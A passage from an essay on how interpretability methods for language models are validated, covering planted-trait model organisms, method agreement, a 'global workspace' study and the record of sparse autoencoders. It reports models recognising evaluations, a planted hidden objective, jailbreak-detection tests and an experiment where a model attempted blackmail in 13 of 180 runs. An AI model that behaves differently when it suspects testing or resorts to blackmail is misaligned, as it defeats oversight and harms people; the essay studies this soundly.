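and to choose *q* so that the model keeps the trait but otherwise stays close to the original. In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, and it became too weak only at 0.6 or below.

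They also propose checking how natural an organism's activations are by seeing whether Patchscope reveals the planted trait. This partly restores the circularity, because if Patchscope doesn't reveal the trait, the organism may be realistic or Patchscope may be unable to read it. If researchers keep only the organisms whose traits stay hidden, they assume that natural traits would also be invisible to Patchscope, and they build a test on which similar tools are bound to do badly. To find out how visible a natural trait should be, they would need natural traits already identified in some other way.

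### Traits that arose without planning

None of these studies tests whether a tool's score on planted traits predicts its score on traits that nobody planted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) comes closer, because its trait was partly there already. Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and mention it in their written reasoning. The researchers trained one to output a special marker instead of mentioning it. The original model almost never produced the marker, but across 3,176 prompts from 16 benchmarks, the trained model tended to produce it where the original had mentioned a test.

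Finetuning created the marker but not the ability to recognise tests. The marker therefore labels an unplanned trait without relying on an interpretability method, and connects planted traits to natural ones somewhat as Wedgwood's silver connected his clay to the mercury thermometer. The connection is imperfect because the model produced the marker in response to features that made a prompt look like a test, such as a structured answer format, but not in response to signs of the asker's intent. Training the model to produce the marker may also have left its own trace, which a tool could detect instead of the model's recognition of tests.

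### What a good record is worth if it may not transfer

The earlier Bayesian example shows how much depends on transfer, meaning whether a method that is reliable on test cases is also reliable on ordinary networks. A reliable method there was right nine times in ten, and an unreliable one was no better than a coin toss. Suppose the doubter, who gives the disputed property a probability of 0.1, tries the method on ten model organisms and it gets nine right. A reliable method does this with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.387, and an unreliable one with probability 10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.010. Her trust in the method rises from 0.5 to

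0.387 ÷ (0.387 + 0.010) ≈ 0.98.

If she is sure that this reliability transfers, a positive result on the disputed network raises her probability for the property from 0.10 to 0.47. Suppose instead that she thinks transfer is only 50% likely, and that without it the method does no better than chance on the disputed network. Her trust in the method there is then about 0.49, and a positive result raises her probability only to 0.20, no higher than the 0.21 she would have reached without any calibration.

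| Chance of transfer | Property present, after a positive | Property present, after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| No calibration | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Testing more model organisms of the same kind would hardly help her. Even if a thousand of them made her certain that the method worked on planted traits, her confidence after a positive result would be at most 0.21 as long as she gave transfer an even chance. Organisms made in different ways would help more, because consistent success on them would give her a reason to raise the chance she assigns to transfer.

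The calculation also depends on what a method does when it fails to transfer. Suppose it finds nothing on natural traits, as it might if it had relied on the traces of narrow finetuning. With an even chance of transfer, a positive result would then raise the doubter's probability to about 0.45, almost as much as if transfer were certain, because a method that failed to transfer would not give a positive result. A negative result would lower her probability only to 0.06, so it should reassure her little. Activation oracles are closer to the coin toss, since they tend to give an answer whether or not they have found anything.

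Researchers could measure how often a tool raises false alarms by also testing it on models without the planted trait, as Adebayo and colleagues did with spurious cues.

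## Agreement between methods and the question of a single right answer

Planted mechanisms and traits give researchers a known right answer, but only for networks they have built or altered. On an ordinary network, they can still check whether results agree. They can rerun one method with changes that should make no difference, as Regnault did when he tested mercury thermometers made with several kinds of glass, or they can use different methods to answer the same question. Researchers can run these tests without knowing the right answer, but the tests assume that there is only one, as Regnault assumed that a bath has a single temperature.

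### Why agreement can be evidence

Ian Hacking's best-known example of agreement comes from microscopes. An electron microscope shows small dark bodies in red blood platelets, but the microscope might be producing them. Biologists can mount the same platelets on a grid with labelled squares and find the same bodies in the same places with a fluorescence microscope. The electron microscope detects electrons passing through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope detects light the specimen gives off. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two processes this different repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

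The philosopher Sylvia Culp turned this into a reply to Collins in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry: Breaking Data-Technique Circles* (1995). She accepted that scientists need theory to interpret the raw output of any technique. But if several techniques rely on different theories and still give the same result, no single mistaken assumption can explain the agreement. The techniques must therefore rest on independent assumptions, a stronger condition than using different equipment.

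Suppose two methods each detect a feature 90% of the time when it is present and report it 10% of the time when it is absent. If their errors are independent, two positives multiply the odds that the feature is present by 0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81. If instead half of each method's false positives come from a fault that affects both, the chance of two false positives rises from 0.01 to about 0.053, and two positives multiply the odds by only about 15. One positive alone multiplies the odds by 9, so the second method adds very little.

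### What three common methods share

A team that has found a "deception" feature with a sparse autoencoder might train a probe on the same layer and find that the probe's direction is nearly the same as the feature's. It might then add that direction to the model's activations and see more false answers. The methods have a good deal in common, so these three results are less independent than they look.

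| | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it looks | The chosen layer and positions | The same | The same |
| Form of the concept | One direction, if the probe is linear | One direction | One direction, if that is what the team changes |
| Who defines the concept | Whoever labels the examples | Whoever names the feature | Whoever decides which outputs count |
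| Its own assumption | A simple classifier can read the property | Few features are active at once | The altered activations resemble ordinary ones |

If most of the false answers in the team's examples come from role-play, all three methods may pick up role-play. The probe can use it to separate the examples, the autoencoder may have a feature for it, and adding the direction will make the model play a role and say false things. The intervention shows that the model sometimes uses the direction, but not that the direction represents deception.

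The team would learn more by changing what the methods share than by adding a fourth method that uses the same activations and labels. It could collect false statements that involve no role-play, look at other layers, or have someone else label the examples.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and data scientists had no principled way to resolve these disagreements.

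Some of this disagreement is harmless because attribution methods can measure different things. For example, suppose a model's output equals its input up to a limit of 1, and the input is 3. A gradient method gives the input a score of 0, since changing it slightly has no effect on the output. A method that replaces the input with 0 gives it a score of 1, since the output falls from 1 to 0. Both scores are correct. Disagreement shows that something is wrong only when the methods are supposed to measure the same thing.

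Even a single measure can give conflicting scores for the same circuit. To see how faithful a circuit is, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that this score depends heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest. Researchers can disable whole components or only their connections, and can replace an activation with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt.

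One cause of disagreement between methods is a component that always adds the same amount, as some in InterpBench probably do. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5 points more than the wrong one, and 3 of those points come from the circuit and 2 from such a component outside it. If a researcher sets the outside component to zero, 3 of the 5 points remain and the circuit scores 60 per cent. If she sets it to its average, all 5 remain and the circuit scores 100 per cent. Researchers can therefore compare two circuits' scores only if they disable the rest of the network in the same way for both.

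Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, and a network with three internal numbers is enough to show it. For an input *x*, let these be

h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0, h₃ = *x*,

and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃, which equals *x*. The first number carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work.

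A researcher runs the network on *x* = 1 and tries to make it behave as if *x* were 5. She copies over the activation from *x* = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. This raises each of them by 2, so h₁ becomes 3, h₂ becomes 2 and h₃ stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as she intended. A probe restricted to this direction would also recover *x* perfectly. The probe and the intervention therefore agree on a direction that the network doesn't use in its ordinary computation. She could discover the mistake by changing h₁ and h₂ separately.

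*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed. Wu and colleagues, whose method Makelov's team had criticised, replied in part that their explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the goal is only control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model normally works, because in the example the intervention controls the output through an otherwise unused pathway.

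The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark reduces some of these problems by scoring all methods on the same tasks with the same procedures. One part tests how well methods locate a variable, such as an intermediate result, in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. Distributed alignment search learns directions by trying interventions and keeping those that change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. This gave it an advantage because the benchmark also judges success by interventions, so the scores are comparable but don't show that the benchmark's standard is right.

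### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues studied how many explanations one network can have, using a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use.

The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.

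A smaller network shows how one pair of neurons can have two interpretations. For inputs A and B, the first neuron is A + B, and the second is 1.5 − A − B, or zero if that is negative. The output is 6 minus three times the first neuron minus four times the second.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

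One researcher treats any positive activation as "on". For her, the first neuron means "at least one input is 1", the second means "not both are 1", and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. Her colleague sets higher thresholds, 1.5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. For him, the first neuron means "both are 1", the second means "neither is 1", and the output is 1 when both neurons are off. Both accounts fit every row of the table.

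An intervention can distinguish these two accounts. Suppose someone runs the network on two zeros but gives the first neuron the value 2, which it has when both inputs are 1. Both neurons are on under either account, so the first researcher predicts an output of 1 and her colleague predicts 0. The actual output is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which counts as 0 under any sensible threshold. Her colleague's predictions are also correct for every other swap of this kind, if any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

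Méloux and colleagues' second search method uses such interventions from the start. They proposed an algorithm, looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values, and swapped activations between inputs to see whether the output changed as the algorithm required. They tested only two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network between them, so the interventions did not narrow the explanations to one.

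Larger networks had more possible explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks where they found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

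They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers, but if those contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Two circuits count as different even if they share nearly all their connections, and so do two mappings of the same algorithm onto different neurons. Méloux and colleagues regard such mappings as incompatible because they imply different causal pathways. But a network can contain two copies of a mechanism, in which case each mapping describes a real part of the network and is wrong only if taken to describe the whole. The two XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile.

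### Mappings without limits

In these experiments, each intermediate value had to correspond to ranges of activation in particular neurons. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if mappings between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, the mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on indirect object identification with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

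Roughly, this is possible because a network's activations usually differ for every input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore recover the input from an activation and compute the values that the algorithm would have at that point. When a researcher swaps one of those values, the mapping can produce a new activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the mapping performed.

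A perfect score on an intervention test is evidence about a network only if the researcher has limited what the mapping can do. Hewitt and Liang had already used control tasks to expose the same weakness in probes. Sutter and colleagues' result is more surprising because many researchers had regarded interventions as the solution to it.

### Restricting the answer or accepting several

Researchers can respond by allowing fewer explanations, usually only those with linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to a direction or a small set of directions. This prevents a mapping from doing much calculation, and researchers can test whether the restriction is tight enough by trying to fit the same algorithm to a random network. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store variables linearly, and a linear mapping will miss any variable stored in another way.

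Another restriction is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity picked out a single explanation in their experiments. They also question why a researcher should reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron than its rival. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. The researcher would then have to show that the excluded parts make no difference, as well as that the circuit works by itself.

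The alternative is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it helps people predict or control what the network does, and several explanations may do so equally well.

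This is reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions about everything a user cares about, but less reasonable when they differ about an intervention that nobody has tried yet. The two accounts of the small XOR network seemed equivalent until someone changed the first neuron by itself. Researchers with several surviving explanations should therefore look for an experiment whose result the explanations predict differently before concluding that the choice is a matter of taste.

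When more than one circuit can correctly explain the same behavior, comparing the results of two circuit-finding methods is a weaker test of whether either is right. The methods may return different circuits that are both correct, or return the same circuit only because both are biased toward small ones.

### The checks in a study of a "global workspace"

A well-known theory in neuroscience holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, in a "global workspace". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's Claude models have something with a similar function, a small set of internal representations that holds the concepts a model can report and reason with, while most of the model's processing happens elsewhere. They make no claim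 about subjective experience.

They found these representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in an activation **h** would alter the model's final-layer activations at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**.

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and uses the model's output weights to turn the result into a ranked list of words. These are words the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

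Gurnee and colleagues compared five ways of calculating J for the lens, each with means and medians, and found only modest differences in the results. A lens made from just ten prompts outperformed the two older tools they compared it with. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on arbitrary settings, but these comparisons wouldn't detect an error shared by every version of the lens.

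Comparisons between the lens and other tools are harder to interpret. The logit lens skips J and applies the output weights directly. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer so that its readings match the model's final prediction. All three tools agree closely in the last few layers, but this is nearly guaranteed because the model has little left to compute and all three apply the same output weights. In the first third of the network, the logit and tuned lenses use very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet neither produces meaningful readings, so agreement between two of the three tools would have been a poor guide to which one to trust.

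Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used prompts for which they knew in advance what intermediate step the model should take, such as "spider". The Jacobian lens found more of these steps than either of the other methods on all six sets of prompts. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next word, and its readings tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. This check doesn't use any lens to determine the correct intermediate steps, but it assumes that the model takes the step a person would expect.

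The paper's other checks depend on the Jacobian lens to very different degrees.

| Check | Result | Role of the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the intermediate concept in a two-step question | The answer changes as expected in 54% to 70% of cases, depending on the model | Finds the concept and makes the swap |
| Locate the workspace from statistics about the readings | It begins a little over a third of the way through the network | Supplies all the data |
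| Repeat the swaps with probes made from average activations | 61% succeed with the part of the probe that the lens can express, 28% with the rest | Divides the probe into two parts |
| Look for a planted hidden objective | "Reward" or "bias" appears in the readings, but not in those of a model without the objective | Makes the reading |
| Feed the model a blend of two words | It commits to one word at about the layer where the workspace begins | None in the main measurement |

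When Gurnee and colleagues swap "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changes from 8 to 6, which anyone can see without the lens. But they built the lens from effects on the model's output, so we would expect its directions to affect the output. The direction for "spider" might also contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any reasoning. To test this, they swapped the answers directly, which worked only in later layers. The swap of "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, before the model had computed the answer.

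The probes are more independent because they were built without the lens. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that hint at it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The part of each probe that the lens could express accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance but produced most of the effect. When they repeated the swaps with the remaining part and stopped the concept from re-entering the workspace, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent. However, they used the lens to divide the probes, and a part chosen for its resemblance to directions that affect the output should be expected to affect the output more.

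The cleanest check uses blended words. Gurnee and colleagues worried that the workspace might only appear to start where it does because the lens cannot read earlier layers. They therefore replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input embeddings, varied the proportions, and measured how far the activation at each layer lay between the activations for the two unmixed names. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, where the lens statistics also change, it stayed near the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something probably does change at that depth, though a model could settle on one interpretation of a word without having a workspace.

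Outside scientists influenced some of these tests. Anthropic collected several responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, objected in their first draft that the study had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that they find in brains. They proposed presenting a stimulus at different strengths, and later noted that the results added to the study on ambiguous inputs show such a transition.

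In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model from another developer. A coding error or a peculiarity of Claude is therefore unlikely to explain the original results. The replication is weaker evidence against errors in the lens, since he used the same technique. His results differed on some of the prompts he examined, where swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the control that separates "spider" from "8" may be less clear in Qwen.

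Nanda gives more weight to a result that did not need the lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the same bands of layers when they estimated the directions for these numbers from average differences in activations. The two methods share the model, its activations and the assumption that each number has a direction. But only the lens uses gradients, so a fault in the averaged gradients would not explain why the methods agree on the order.

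Nanda is more sceptical about an experiment on blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model that seemed to recognise an artificial scenario. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and in 13 afterwards. They concluded that the model had been holding back because it recognised the test. Nanda suggests that the intervention may mainly have stopped the model from writing such words, which would affect whatever it wrote next. It is hard to separate these explanations using the lens, because it defines a concept by the word the model is inclined to produce.

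Gurnee and colleagues expect better tools to find somewhat different directions, and they propose a way to decide when two tools have found the same workspace. Let d_F(**x**) be the distance from an activation **x** to the nearest point that tool F can express, and d_G(**x**) the same for tool G. The difference between the tools is then

Δ = √(average of (d_F(**x**) − d_G(**x**))²).

This allows two tools to agree even if they have no directions in common, which suits a network with several valid descriptions, but it may be too permissive. If every activation had equal components along two perpendicular directions, a tool that captured only the first and a tool that captured only the second would always have errors of the same size, so Δ would be zero even though the tools had found different things.

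## Repeated correction and practical success: the record of sparse autoencoders

Thermometers improved because people used imperfect ones to find their flaws. The Jacobian lens is too new for anyone to know whether it will improve in the same way, but sparse autoencoders have a longer record. Since 2023, researchers have made large claims for them, found a basic fault, redesigned them, built a benchmark to compare the designs, and then found faults in the benchmark. Meanwhile, many researchers who had been enthusiastic about the method turned to other work.

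### Early claims and the scores behind them

In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, reported that sparse autoencoders could split a language model's activations into features that people could understand. Individual neurons had been hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the user asked. That same year Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The project used more than a fifth of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

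Researchers compared designs mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, and counted a design as better if it reproduced the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But training already optimises both quantities, so a good score mostly shows that the training worked. The score is evidence about the model's own features only if the model stores concepts in the way the autoencoder assumes. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, and still provide no insight into the model.

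Researchers also scored features on readability, meaning whether a person or a language model could describe when a feature was active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explain how averaging these scores can mislead. Suppose that 9,000 of an autoencoder's 10,000 features each detect one pair of words, and that the other 1,000 carry everything else in a form nobody can describe. Average readability is then 90 per cent. But if each readable feature is active on one word in 100,000 and each unreadable one on half of all words, readable features account for only about one in 5,500 activations. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting features by how often they are active.

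None of these scores could establish that the model used the features. Heap and colleagues later found that readability scores differed little between large trained models and models with random weights. To check the features directly, researchers would have needed a list of the features the model uses, which is what they had built autoencoders to find.

### A feature for S that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *A is for Absorption* by choosing a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They used prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" to get Gemma-2-2B to name first letters. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then looked for the autoencoder feature most similar to each probe. Many Gemma Scope features seemed to stand for letters, but no autoencoder classified first letters as well as the probes.

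One autoencoder had a feature, number 6510, that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, and it was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various forms, was active instead. A researcher who looked only at the texts on which feature 6510 was most active would not have noticed the gap.

Feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, only about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so the two features contributed similar amounts of the S direction. Zeroing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the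 specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

Someone could defend the autoencoder by describing feature 6510 as "starts with S, except for 'short'". That describes when the feature is active, but the intervention suggests that the model treats "short" like other words that start with S.

A small calculation shows why training produces the exception. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is **s** + **t**. An autoencoder can represent it with two features, one along **s** and one along **t**, each active at strength 1. It can also use a single feature along **s** + **t**, active at strength √2, and leave the S feature off. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a common sparsity penalty adds up the strengths, giving 2 for the first and about 1.41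 for the second, so training favours the second.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another did, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Absorption appeared only in that pair.

Chanin and colleagues showed that an autoencoder trained for sparsity can fail to recover a model's features even when those features are directions and few are active at once. Researchers had expected these two conditions to be enough. The failure occurs because some features imply others, which is common. For example, every pig is a mammal, and every comma is a punctuation mark. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser autoencoders. A feature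 that seems to track deception could therefore miss particular kinds of deception without any visible sign.

They also defined an absorption rate, the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but the letter's main features miss, while a more specific feature represents the first letter instead. The rate depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples. It probably misses some cases, such as those where several features share the absorbed information. It does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to another position in the text.

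### Redesign and a common benchmark

The Matryoshka design, whose first few features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, was a direct response to absorption. Suppose those first few include the S feature but not the one for "short". On "short", the reconstruction misses only **t** if the S feature is active, a squared error of 1, but misses **s** + **t** if it is off, a squared error of 2. Training therefore now penalizes a gap in the general feature.

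*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compared the Matryoshka design with BatchTopK, a standard design, on Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had about 65,000 features, with an average of 40 active at a time.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variance reproduced | 72% | 70% |

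The new design was slightly worse on reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers could recognise it as an improvement only because the discovery of absorption had given them another measure. Other groups tried other remedies, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applied Matching Pursuit to hierarchical features, although results on SynthSAEBench were later evidence against that design.

SAEBench combined absorption with seven other measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders and used it to compare seven designs. With 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, editing one fact without disturbing others, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. As the number of features grew, absorption worsened clearly in every other design but only slightly in Matryoshka.

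The results were less consistent on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, where Matryoshka lost its advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows that researchers can keep trusting a score by attributing inconsistent results to the model.

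David Chanin, who had helped discover absorption and worked on SAEBench, later audited the benchmark. The audit's synthetic tests had already cast doubt on two of the scores on which Matryoshka did well. Chanin also ran the benchmark five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the scores varied by chance.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
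|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Two autoencoders that scored 0.72 and 0.75 on ordinary sparse probing might therefore be equally good. Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different version scored best in each round of training. A developer who trains each version once could easily choose one because of a lucky run and build on it.

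The audit did not cover the absorption score, because that score measures one fault, not overall quality. The fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is also far larger than the differences that the noisier scores could not resolve. Matryoshka probably reduces absorption, but the evidence that its features are better in general is weaker. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't guarantee the same important features after retraining or a change in sparsity.

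### Tests judged without interpretability

Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders will one day help people detect deception, the method should already make something possible that was difficult before. They proposed a different kind of test, in which researchers pick a task they can describe without mentioning interpretability and compare autoencoders with the best simple alternative. Both believers and doubters can see whether the method succeeds at such a task, as they could when the laser builders Collins studied tried to vaporise concrete.

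They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. They expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

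The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered.

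In March 2025 the team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It cited similar results from other groups and said that its own results alone would not have changed its plans.

One of those other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), tested classifiers on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions. Logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in every condition. The study also tested whether adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods helped, since a method that seldom wins may still be valuable if researchers can tell when to use it. There was no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them until they found a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared. SAEBench later adopted the study's larger set of datasets,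 and Chanin found that this version of sparse probing was the most reliable score in the audit.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested how well different methods could steer a model to write about a chosen concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four settings in two Gemma models. A language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. If the chosen concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent answer about the bridge to a question about cooking pasta could therefore score 2, 0 and 2, for a final score of 0.

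Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Wu and colleagues also tested whether methods could detect a concept in text. The difference between the average activations on text with and without the concept was among the best detectors and needed only 144 labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had impressed people partly because nobody had compared it with a prompt.

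### Replies from 2026

AxBench took its concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope's features. An autoencoder could therefore lose because a good feature had the wrong description. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features using supervised data. Their autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights. Even without the supervised steps, their procedure chose features that had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels.

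This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what the features could do. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use autoencoders to avoid labeling data. If researchers need labeled examples of a concept to find its feature, they could use the same examples to finetune the model or build a probe.

Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a more general defence in *Position*. They accept that autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argue that the method is especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. On this view, the negative results are correct, but the tests measured the wrong benefit. For example, a probe for harmful intent is better than an autoencoder only if someone has thought to look for harmful intent.

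DeepMind's team made such a discovery. An early version of its training data combined harmful prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another. One of the best features for separating them responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. It corrected the data, and the correction probably also helped the linear probe that later outperformed the autoencoders.

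But autoencoders also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar flaws in datasets by using simpler methods, such as reading the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly. In Marks and colleagues' audit for a hidden objective, ordinary semantic search was a good alternative to autoencoders. With one AuditBench model, an autoencoder helped the agent, but prefilling helped it more. Peng and colleagues are right that known and unknown concepts call for different tests. The existing tests of discovery provide some support for autoencoders but don't show a clear advantage over other methods.

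### What a useful tool can prove

Practical tests show whether a method is useful for a task, but they are weaker evidence that its description of the network is true. Carnot was right about ideal engines even though he treated heat as a fluid. Similarly, a steering direction might work well even if it is mislabelled. If a feature labelled "honesty" really tracks formal language, amplifying it could still reduce false answers in the situations researchers happen to test.

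Failure is also ambiguous. The test by Smith and colleagues showed clearly which classifier to use, but it was much less clear what the features were. They suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. The autoencoder may also have missed the right concepts, or represented accidental patterns just as clearly as the right concepts. They say they are no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

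The question-mark feature avoided this problem because the team could check the suggestion by reading the data, regardless of whether the feature's description was accurate or the model used the feature. Researchers can check this way when an autoencoder suggests something about a dataset or a model's visible behaviour, but not when the claim is that a model has an internal state of deceiving, which is the kind of claim that makes the experimenter's regress severe.

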